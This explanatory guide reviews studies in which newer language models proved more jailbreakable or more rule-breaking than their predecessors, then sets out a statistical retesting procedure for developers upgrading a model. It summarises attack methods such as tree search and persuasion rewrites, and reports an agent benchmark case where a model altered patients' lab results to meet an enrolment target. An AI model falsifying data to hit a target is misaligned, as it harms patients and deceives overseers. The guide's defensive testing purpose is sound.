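Several research teams have put old and new versions of models through the same tests, and in some cases the new version did worse. Providers keep working on safety, so a developer replacing a retiring model has reason to expect its successor to be at least as safe. But a developer short of time who skips the new test and treats the old attack success rate as an upper limit could underestimate how often attacks succeed against the new version.

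### Three Anthropic models

In the September 2026 revision of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco compares Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Each model faced the same 7,826 harmful requests under two attack methods, which makes 15,652 attempts per model. The panel of five judges described earlier confirmed the successes. In tree search, an attacker model tries several wordings of a request and uses the replies to choose which wordings to develop further. Franco counts a whole search as one attempt. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request persuasively, but only once.

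| Confirmed successes | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Both methods | 902 (5.76%) | 426 (2.72%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |

The overall rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled in Fable 5.1. Persuasion accounts for two thirds of the increase.

Fixed disguises, such as text encodings, rarely worked. Franco tried six of them on every request and confirmed 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 in the same number of attempts on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco did not test them on Fable 5.1. A developer who tested only these disguises would have learned little about how these models differ.

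The averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. These rates, calculated from Franco's counts, cover half of the ten categories:

| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm, such as hate speech | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
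| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

A firm that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would have a higher attack success rate overall but a much lower one for cybersecurity. (Franco writes that Fable 5 did best in nine categories. By the counts it was eight, because Opus 4.8 did slightly better on information and politics.)

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in every category except child safety, where successful attacks fell from 77 to 75. That total barely changed because successes by tree search fell from 76 to 41 while successes by persuasion rose from 1 to 34.

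### Silence and a new attacker

Fable 5 owes part of its low rate to not answering. It returned a non-empty response to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Counting only the answered attempts changes the comparison for tree search much more than for persuasion:

| Success rate among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
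| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

For tree search, the gap between the two Fable models shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2.3. Franco describes this gap as "exactly zero" in the list of limitations, which contradicts these figures. Franco's conclusion that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion is plausible, but each model answered a different set of attempts. If Fable 5 gave no answer to the most dangerous requests, the ones it did answer were easier to handle safely.

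An operator can count an empty reply as a failed attack, so the rates over all attempts are the right ones for estimating attack risk. But a model that returns empty replies this often under attack may also return them to honest customers, and Franco did not test legitimate requests.

Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker, which is a more serious problem. Franco added Fable 5.1 in a later round and attacked it with the newer Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B, both modified to remove their refusals. Franco doubts that a better attacker explains the whole increase, because a better attacker should help both methods about equally and should not have lowered the tree-search rate for child safety.

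The first of these arguments is weak because tree search can recover from a badly written prompt by trying again, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the first prompt, so a better writer may help persuasion far more. The model that flagged apparent successes during tree search also changed. The panel confirmed 93.8% of what the new one flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5, which suggests that the new one was stricter and may have missed some successes.

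Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the increase comes from the attacker, but Franco has not done this. Franco therefore defends only the direction of the change, not its size. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

### Nine families of agents under pressure

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared old and new model versions in nine product families. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives an agent a task, some rules and a performance target, and measures how often the agent breaks the rules to reach the target. There is no attacker. In one scenario, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model changed the lab results of the other 25.

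The benchmark has 40 scenarios with two versions of the instructions, so each model had about 80 runs. A panel of language models judged whether each run contained deliberate misconduct.

| Versions compared | Old | New | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
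| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Five of the nine newer models engaged in misconduct less often than their predecessors, and four did so more often. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are larger than sampling error would plausibly explain, and GPT's becomes borderline after a rough Holm correction for the nine comparisons. All five decreases could be due to sampling error, although the average severity of the agents' behaviour clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

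These results matter to a developer whose assistant uses tools and works towards targets, because an upgrade could make it more willing to break rules even when no user is hostile. They don't directly measure resistance to attackers. Li and colleagues also ran each version of a scenario only once per model, so their intervals account for the choice of scenarios but not for variation between repeated runs.

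### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. A program evolved attacks separately against each generation and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, text encoding and kind of harm. The success rate is the share of kept attacks that obtained harmful content.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
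|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, mean of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| 400 plain requests, one run | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Attacks succeeded more often in all three runs on Gemma 3 than in any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. However, comparing two versions with three runs each can't give a p-value below 0.10, because six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely. Mitra calls the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and the fall to Gemma 4 directional only.

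The plain requests give some further support, since a gap between 5.2% and 11.3% on 400 requests is unlikely to come from the choice of requests alone. The judge is a bigger concern because it was a small model, and a larger one agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so we can't separate the effect of newer training from that of size.

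Mitra then replayed the attacks evolved on each generation against the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. These percentages include attacks that had already failed on the original model, so they don't measure the share of successful attacks that carried over. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, that share was at most about 7%, because 33.7% of all attacks evolved on Gemma 3 succeeded there and 2.4% succeeded on Gemma 4.

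The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that standard about 45% of the attacks replayed on Gemma 3 succeeded, instead of 4.5% to 6.7%.

### Evidence that newer models do better

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring, finding that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models than on older ones, most clearly within each model family. The researchers applied 11 known jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and sent the resulting attacks to four Llama models and eight GPT models. They don't estimate the size of the trend or test whether it could be due to chance.

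The attacks are the most likely reason these results differ from the others. When a method needed a model for developing attacks, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o mini, both of which are old. Mitra's replays show that testing a newer model with attacks developed on an older one can mislead. Attacks evolved on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, but attacks evolved on Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. A developer who only replayed the Gemma 2 attacks would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer.

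The judge is a less convincing explanation for the falling trend. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response answers the harmful question completely, and they note that smaller models often fail this standard because they can't follow complicated attack instructions. If that also applies to older models, the standard makes them look safer than they are, which would hide a falling trend.

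The increases in the other two studies don't depend on a particular standard either. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Fable 5 whether one judge's vote was enough or all five had to agree, and Gemma 3 had the highest rate by both of Mitra's definitions. We don't know how accurate JailMeter's judge is on newer models, because Huang and colleagues compared it with human labels only on responses from GPT-4o mini.

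The model families may also matter. Huang and colleagues tested Llama and GPT, Franco tested Claude, and Mitra tested Gemma, so no family appears in two of these studies. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which updates of GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve robustness to attack. A downward trend over eight GPT models can also include an increase from one model to the next, and a developer who upgrades usually makes only one such step.

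### Why single weaknesses move when the average does not

Different attacks may succeed against a newer version even if the overall success rate stays the same. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of this comes from chance in training. They started from small public models with about a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three came from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

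That produced 150 models. Each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often two models failed to refuse each prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that reliably beats one also reliably beats the other | The same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
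| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not given |

("Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. The last column compares 91 attack templates.)

Suppose 100 prompts reliably beat one model. On average, about 61 of them will also reliably beat a model from a second training run on the same data. If the second model's total is also 100, about 39 of its prompts won't be among the first model's 100. Some of those 39 will have worked on the first model too, but less often.

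To look for a cause, the researchers also adjusted one model's internal tendency to refuse each prompt to match that of a model from another run. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for a shared run. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from which prompts trigger a refusal, which the training data don't fully determine.

To check whether this depended on the safety data, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one data collection with different public safety examples. The correlation was 0.178 higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models from separate runs, compared with 0.175 under the original safety data, so the effect of the pretraining run isn't specific to one set of safety examples. But the two models in each comparison had the same safety data, so we can't tell from this result how much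 changing that data would change a model's weaknesses. A provider's update may well include such a change.

Commercial models are far larger than these, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale. The judge also mistook many refusals for compliance, though human labels on four of the models still showed a gap between shared and separate pretraining runs. Developers often can't tell whether a new version comes from a new pretraining run or from further training of the old model.

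Individual results also change between models in tests of real products. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b on the same 80 runs. The larger model failed in ten runs where the smaller one had behaved properly, and behaved properly in four where the smaller one had failed. The number of runs with misconduct therefore rose by only six, taking the overall rate from 28.8% to 36.2%.

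Santos de Moura and colleagues found something similar in the security of code written by 32 models from seven families. In every family, the newest generation wrote more working, secure code than the first generation. Yet the newest proprietary models made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

### Carrying an old result over

These studies show that a newer model isn't always at least as safe as its predecessor, but they don't show how often an upgrade reduces safety. Researchers are probably more likely to publish a surprising decline than an uneventful upgrade, and none of these teams tested a finished application with its own instructions and filters. The nine model families in ODCV-Bench come closest to an unselected sample, and some upgrades there improved safety while others reduced it.

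A developer therefore can't add attempts on the old version to attempts on the new one. If the old version withstood 299 independent attacks and the new one has withstood 56, the upper bound for the new version is 5.2%. A smaller upper bound would need evidence that the two versions behave alike. If the attacks that beat the old version all fail on the new one, that is also weak evidence of improvement, as the replay from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 illustrates.

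The old rate can still help with planning. In the two attack studies, the largest change in an overall rate between consecutive versions was a tripling, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The shop in the earlier example launched model B with a $50 refund cap and an attack success rate of 8%. If the successor's rate were triple that, or 24%, and nothing else changed, the expected monthly loss would rise from about $2,400 to $3,200, still well below model A's $7,094 with the same cap. Without the cap, at $1,000 per successful attack, the same change would cost another $16,000 a month.

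The shop can still rely on the cap and on its restricted order-lookup tool after an upgrade, as long as the code and permissions behind them haven't changed.

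## How to test again after a change

Before the shop moves its customers to a new version of the model, it has to measure the attack success rate again. As long as the provider still serves the old version, the shop can send the same attacks to both and compare the rates.

A full retest goes in this order:

1. Freeze the candidate, meaning one snapshot together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings.
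2. Write the release gate before seeing any results.
3. Run a few quick tests, and stop if the candidate fails one.
4. Run the old and new versions side by side on a fixed set of attacks, with the same judge.
5. Develop fresh attacks against the new version.
6. Review every new failure.
7. Repair the application's instructions, if that could help.
8. Test the repaired system on attacks that nobody used for the repair.
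9. Release it to a small share of users, then to everyone, and keep the old version ready for a rollback.

### What triggers a new test

A new model version is the obvious reason to test again. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, also lists edited instructions, changes to the retrieval software and updates to the documents it searches as triggers. All of these can change an assistant's behaviour even when the surrounding product's code stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security events, especially if the application has access to tools or private data.

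Most changes don't need the whole procedure at once:

| Change | Test at once | Test later |
|---|---|---|
| The provider offers a new snapshot or announces a retirement | Hard limits, output format, some legitimate requests | The full procedure, before release |
| An alias has moved, or monitoring suggests a silent change | The same, on the live system | The fixed set, compared with stored results |
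| Edited instructions | The same | The fixed set, with old and new instructions side by side |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Permission checks and attacks on the tool | Fresh attacks on everything the tool can reach |
| New retrieved documents | Permission checks and a search for planted instructions | Attacks hidden in documents |
| A new or changed filter | Requests it should block and requests it should let through | The fixed set and a larger sample of legitimate requests |

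The quick tests are meant to find large problems. If attacks on hard limits succeed 10% of the time, a test with 30 attacks has a 96% chance of at least one success. If they succeed 1% of the time, the chance is only 26%. A quick test can rule out a bad candidate early, but passing it is not enough for a release.

### Why the suite needs both fixed and fresh attacks

A fixed set of attacks keeps the test the same while the system changes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies this idea to a public benchmark by setting out the whole method, from experimental design to grading and reporting, so that people can compare later evaluations with it. An application developer can do the same on a small scale by saving the exact wording of 200 attacks.

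The Gemma replays showed that a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as the attacks age. The developer therefore also needs attacks aimed at the new version, for example from an automated attacker that gets 20 tries at each of 50 goals.

The fresh attacks should stay out of the side-by-side comparison, because an attacker who has practised on the new version will make it look worse. A fixed set containing only attacks that beat the old version has the opposite effect and makes the new version look better. Suppose 100 attacks each have a 10% chance of success on both versions. About ten will succeed on the old one. If the developer keeps only those ten, the new version will resist nine of them on average and look much safer, although nothing has changed. The fixed set should therefore include the attacks that failed against the old version.

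The developer can compare the versions under adaptive attack by giving the same attacker the same number of tries against each version separately. The developer can add new attacks that succeed to a list of known weaknesses, check each one at every retest, and leave them out of the success rate.

### Running the two versions side by side

In the first run, only the model should differ, so that any change in the results comes from the model. Later runs can include new instructions.

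The developer has to test the new model with the instructions that will go live, as Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family sort comments into toxic and non-toxic, using four sets of instructions. On one dataset, moving from the March 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo to the June one lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest instructions, but raised it by about four points with instructions that included two examples. More than half of the model changes they studied raised accuracy with some instructions and lowered it with others. The models are now obsolete and the task was not a security test, but nothing suggests that attack results depend less on the instructions.

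Testers should also query the two versions over the same period, in random order. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by querying them one after the other over two weeks, so any change on OpenAI's servers during that time would look like a difference between the models.

The same snapshot of the judge model has to score both versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three pairs of old and new models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The newer judges were not consistently stricter. One, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each.

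If the old judge is being retired too, the developer should replace it in a separate step. Zhang and Yang propose first trying the new judge on a small set of reference examples, with about 200 gradings in total, to see which of three problems it has. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can adjust for that. If the order of the examples has changed, the new judge has to grade everything again. If nearly all examples get the same score, the developer shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds only after seeing part of their data, and then tried them on two more pairs of judges.

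### An example with 200 attacks

Suppose that a developer sends 200 attacks to both versions. Ten succeed on the old version and 12 on the new one:

| | New version resists | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 182 | 8 | 190 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The new version has fixed six failures and added eight. The attack success rate rose from 5% to 6%. The developer has decided beforehand to accept a worsening of less than 3 points. Whether the new version passes depends on how the gate uses that limit:

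| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The observed worsening is below 3 points | 1 point | Release |
| McNemar's test finds no significant difference | p = 0.79 | Release |
| The 95% upper bound on the worsening is below 3 points | 4.1 points | Do not release yet |

The first rule ignores chance. The second, which many developers would probably choose, treats a lack of evidence that the new version is worse as evidence that it isn't. If the new version were really 4 points worse, with new failures on 7% of attacks and fixes on 3%, McNemar's test on 200 attacks would find no significant difference more than half the time. With fewer attacks, the test would miss the difference even more often, so a developer could make a release more likely by testing less.

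*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated the second and third kinds of rule. The simulation covered 32 categories of task, with 512 paired results in each, and the updated model was slightly worse than the limit allowed in one category. A rule that blocked the update only after detecting significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required proof in every category.

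The 99.7% is an extreme case, because the update exceeded the limit by only 0.2 points and the first rule became more lenient as the number of categories grew. In the paper's example of serious harm, a model is 20 points worse, the limit is 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The first rule would still release this model 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

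### The test that a version is no worse

The third rule is what statisticians call a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, and the developer releases the version only if the results contradict that assumption. With N attacks sent to both versions, the upper bound on the worsening is

(new − fixed)/N + 1.645 × √[(new + fixed)/N − ((new − fixed)/N)²] ÷ √N

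where "new" and "fixed" are the numbers of new failures and fixed failures. In the example this gives 1% + 1.645 × 1.87%, or 4.1%. The attacks on which both versions agree affect the result only through N.

This formula uses a normal approximation, and only 14 attacks had different results on the two versions, so it needs a check. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over the four cells of the table gives an upper bound of about 4.2 points and a 15% probability that the new version is worse by more than 3 points. The worsening also can't exceed the rate of new failures, and the exact 95% upper bound on that rate, given 8 new failures in 200, is about 7%. That bound is too pessimistic because it ignores the six fixed failures, but all three upper bounds exceed the 3-point limit.

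The number of attacks needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

6.18 × (share of attacks on which the versions disagree) ÷ (margin − true worsening)²

| Margin | True worsening | Versions disagree on | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | None | 7% | 480 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 7% | 1,080 |
| 3 points | None | 3% | 210 |
| 2 points | None | 7% | 1,080 |
| 5 points | None | 7% | 170 |

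If the two versions are equally vulnerable, the developer in the example needs roughly 480 attacks on each. That number would also be just enough if a larger test gave exactly the same percentages, with the new version 1 point worse. But if the new version is truly 1 point worse, 480 attacks on each give only about a 50% chance of passing. These numbers assume independent attacks, so a set of 200 made up of four wordings for each of 50 goals provides less evidence than 200 independent attacks would.

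A guarantee without any approximation requires many more attacks. Zhang and colleagues mostly use a bound that holds for every distribution of scores. With the 200 attacks in the example, this bound would allow a worsening of up to 18 points, and meeting the 3-point limit with the same percentages would take about 15,000 attacks. In their trial on images of handwritten digits, they had 35 to 37 test images for each digit and a limit of 3 points. None of the updated models passed, even though some were more accurate on average than the old one.

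Developers can sometimes stop a test early if they use a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated tests of whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, ending each test once the answer was clear enough. On average, these tests used 63% as many examples as a fixed-size test. A developer who instead recalculates the ordinary upper bound after every ten attacks, and stops as soon as it falls below 3 points, will approve too many bad versions.

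### Choosing the margin

The margin is the largest worsening the developer would accept in exchange for the upgrade's benefits. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when the new model has advantages that the measured score doesn't capture, such as a lower price.

One way to set the margin is to convert it into money lost. If an application gets 100 hostile conversations a month, a margin of 3 percentage points allows three more successful attacks. At $50 each, they would cost $150 a month, which a cheaper model might easily save. At $1,000 each, they would cost $3,000. Percentage points can also make a change look small. A 3-point rise from 5% increases the rate of successful attacks by more than half, and the same rise from 0.5% multiplies it by seven.

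Another way to set the margin is to make it smaller than any difference that would matter in practice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of models that write code and uses a margin of 3 points. The smallest gain from moving to the next larger model was 5.2 points, so a loss within the margin is smaller than that gain. The study's verdicts stay the same for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, which shows why developers should choose the margin before they see the results.

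Small losses add up over several upgrades. If each of four upgrades is allowed to be up to 3 points worse than the version before it, the last can be 12 points worse than the original model. Zhang and colleagues suggest either comparing every release with the same reference or limiting the total loss across all releases. After the provider has retired the reference model, the developer can still compare new releases with that model's stored responses, as long as the attacks are the same and one judge grades both sets.

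A hard limit allows no violations, so if the new version shows one customer's address to another, the developer can't offset that by fixing six failures elsewhere.

### Release gates by category

A single overall threshold can hide a problem in one category. Chishti and colleagues propose that developers divide their tests into risk categories and set a threshold for each. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and have no security violations. If it misses any threshold, the update waits for a review.

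The researchers tried the approach on seven Claude models, using thresholds chosen by intuition and only 25 prompts, none of which was an attack. The models' database and login code mostly kept working across versions, while tasks with structured output changed more often. The trial shows that a gate that blocks updates when they fail tests can work in principle, but not where to set the thresholds. The researchers warn that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms. If each of 25 tests has a 1% chance of failing by accident, a gate that requires all 25 to pass will block a good update 22% of the time.

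Zhang and colleagues show that requiring a candidate to pass a 5% no-worse test in every category needs no correction for the number of categories, because a bad candidate has to pass the test in the very category where it is worse. The cost is that good candidates fail more often. A category with 50 attacks can't meet a 3-point limit by the exact check even without a single new failure, because the upper bound is still 5.8 points. That takes at least 99 attacks. A developer with 200 attacks in total might therefore write a gate like this:

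| Tests | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacks on hard limits | No confirmed success |
| All other attacks together | Upper bound on the worsening below 3 points |
| Each category of attack | A person reviews any category with more new failures than fixed ones |
| Legitimate requests | Upper bound on the rise in false refusals below 1 point |
| Output format and tool calls | Every failure explained before release |

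### Reviewing the new failures

A new failure can have three explanations: the judge made a mistake, the attack sometimes works on both versions, or the new version is more vulnerable to it. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful attacks as successful will produce about two false new failures in a test of 200. If 80 of the 200 attacks each have a 10% chance of success on both versions, chance alone will produce about seven new failures and seven apparent fixes on average.

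Xu and Wu measured how often a single run is misleading. They asked each of the three GPT models 900 questions on academic knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, repeating each question 50 times. They called a question reliably worse if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Counting each question separately for each of the three model changes, they found 202 reliably worse results.

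They then picked one run at random from each set of 50. Only 87 of the 202 reliably worse questions changed from correct to incorrect in those single runs, so a developer who ran each question once would have missed more than half of them. The single runs showed 175 such changes in total, so about half of the apparent new failures were not reliably worse, and eight were reliably better. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), an earlier study of smaller models with ten runs per question, also used repeated runs to separate real changes from noise.

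Xu and Wu used ordinary questions rather than attacks, and chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. For attacks that nearly always fail, single runs will agree more often. An average can also hide opposite changes. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the mathematics questions, yet it did reliably worse on 6% of them.

The developer can sort out the eight new failures in the example as follows:

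1. Read the full responses to all 14 attacks on which the versions disagreed, with the version names hidden. Correcting the judge's mistakes only among the new failures would favour the new version.
2. Send each confirmed new failure another 20 times to both versions, and leave out the original result, because the developer picked these attacks for having succeeded.
3. Compare the two counts. An attack that succeeds once in 20 on the old version and 12 times on the new one has clearly become more effective. One that succeeds twice on each probably has not.
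4. Group the real changes by harm and by cause, such as one topic, one tool or one kind of disguise.

If one of the eight is the judge's mistake and the other 13 verdicts are correct, the upper bound falls from 4.1 to 3.5 points, which is still above the limit. The replays in step 2 explain individual failures, but they shouldn't change the counts in the no-worse test, because that test already allows for chance.

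Software can help people read and compare the responses. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows two models' outputs side by side and describes how they differ. In a 12-person study, participants found 165 planted errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same amount of time. The feature that marks outputs containing a given error found only 38% of those outputs, so the tool can't replace reading the responses.

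### Repairing the instructions and testing again

Some new failures come from instructions that suited the old model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Tursio, whose search software turns questions into database queries. With the original instructions, GPT-4-32k passed every test, but GPT-4.5-preview passed only 97.3% and GPT-4.1 only 98%. The new models needed more explicit directions. After the team rewrote the instructions, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

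Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had less success with rewriting. They work at Verint, which runs a question-answering service for call centres, and tried several ways of adapting the service's instructions to a new model. None was clearly better than the original text. This may not conflict with Tursio's result. Tursio's problem affected only 2% to 3% of its tests, and Verint's intervals were several points wide, so Verint could easily have missed a gain of that size.

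Neither company reports testing attacks. When a developer changes instructions to stop attacks, the usual risk is that the assistant becomes too cautious. A ban on discussing weapons might stop three new failures but also make a camping shop's assistant refuse to talk about knives. The second run therefore has to repeat the legitimate requests as well as the attacks.

A retest also needs attacks that the developer didn't use for the repair. Tripathi and colleagues revised the instructions and reran their test questions until all of them passed, so their 100% pass rate shows that they fixed the known problems but doesn't measure how often new ones will appear. Their procedure then includes a separate set of regression tests. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed gate as a new attempt that requires new data. Even with fresh attacks each time, a version that is exactly 3 points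 worse has about a 23% chance of passing the gate at least once in five runs, each after a useless repair, compared with 5% in a single run.

The developer can prepare for a retest by writing more attacks than the first run needs and holding the rest back. If the first run uses 480 attacks, another 480 based on the same goals and methods should be ready for the second. A developer who can't produce a second set can still use the old attacks to check a repair, but should then rely more on filters and permissions than on the measured rate of successful attacks.

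Testing several candidates at once creates the same problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the limit. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a bad release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate data and then testing only that one also kept the error rate at its intended level.

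### Releasing to a few users first

After the new version passes the gate, the developer can send a small share of users to it and keep the rest on the old one. This limits the damage from anything the tests missed, but it provides little evidence about attacks. If the shop gives 5% of its users the new version for a week, that version will handle about 1,150 conversations, of which only about one will be hostile.

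The small release is better for finding problems in ordinary use. Among 1,150 conversations, a false refusal rate of 0.5% would produce about six false refusals, and a rate of 3% would produce about 35. Staff would notice that difference, as well as broken output, slow replies and unusual refunds. Assigning each account, rather than each message, to one version makes complaints easier to trace and stops customers from switching versions mid-conversation.

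The shop should write down its rules for a rollback before the release begins. It might roll back after one confirmed breach of a hard limit, or if false refusals exceed 2% of a day's conversations. It needs to keep the old snapshot's name, instructions, filters and settings together, since new instructions may not suit the old model. It also needs to practise the switch once. A rollback doesn't reverse refunds the assistant has already paid.

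Rolling back to the old version may not remove the weakness. If a new attack prompted the rollback, the developer should first try that attack on the old version, which may never have been tested against it. Zhang and colleagues treat the old version as a safe choice by definition, since it can't be worse than itself. That is reasonable for comparing versions, but it doesn't show that the old version was good enough.

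### The cost of testing often

Some developers also run the fixed set every week to detect unannounced changes. If the alarm has a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed, 52 runs produce 2.6 false alarms a year on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. Separate alarms for four categories raise the average to about ten a year, and staff who investigate that many false alarms may check later alarms less carefully.

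A stricter cut-off of 0.1% would produce a false alarm about once in 19 years, but detecting a change of the same size with the same probability would then take about two and a half times as many attacks. Repeating the test after an alarm, and investigating only if the second run also raises one, would take fewer attacks. If the two runs were independent, both would raise a false alarm about once in eight years.

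If the developer compares every weekly run with the same old result, the comparisons are not fully independent. If that result was unusually good by luck, many later weeks will look worse. Averaging several runs to set the baseline reduces this problem. The log-probability and border-input checks cost less to run often, and an alarm from either can trigger a run of the fixed set.

### When the old model is being retired

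When a developer is forced to migrate, they can't keep the old version if the new one fails the test. Testing whether the new system is no worse than the old one still shows what has changed, but the decision depends on whether the new system is acceptable in itself.

In the example, attacks succeeded on the new version 12 times in 200, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. At 100 hostile conversations a month, the shop has to plan for up to ten successful attacks. With the $50 refund cap, these would cost about $500 a month, and the shop might well accept that cost even though the version missed the 3-point limit. Without the cap, each attack would cost $1,000, or about $10,000 a month in total. The hard limits stay the same however close the retirement date is.

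If the new version isn't acceptable, the developer has four options:

| Option | When it fits | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | The failures produce output or requests that a filter can recognise | The fixed set and legitimate requests, with the filter on |
| Choose another model | The failures are spread over many categories | The full procedure, from the beginning |
| Reduce the feature | Most of the harm comes from one tool or topic | That the assistant can no longer reach the tool |
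| Shut the assistant down | It breaks a hard limit and no repair works in time | That customers reach a member of staff instead |

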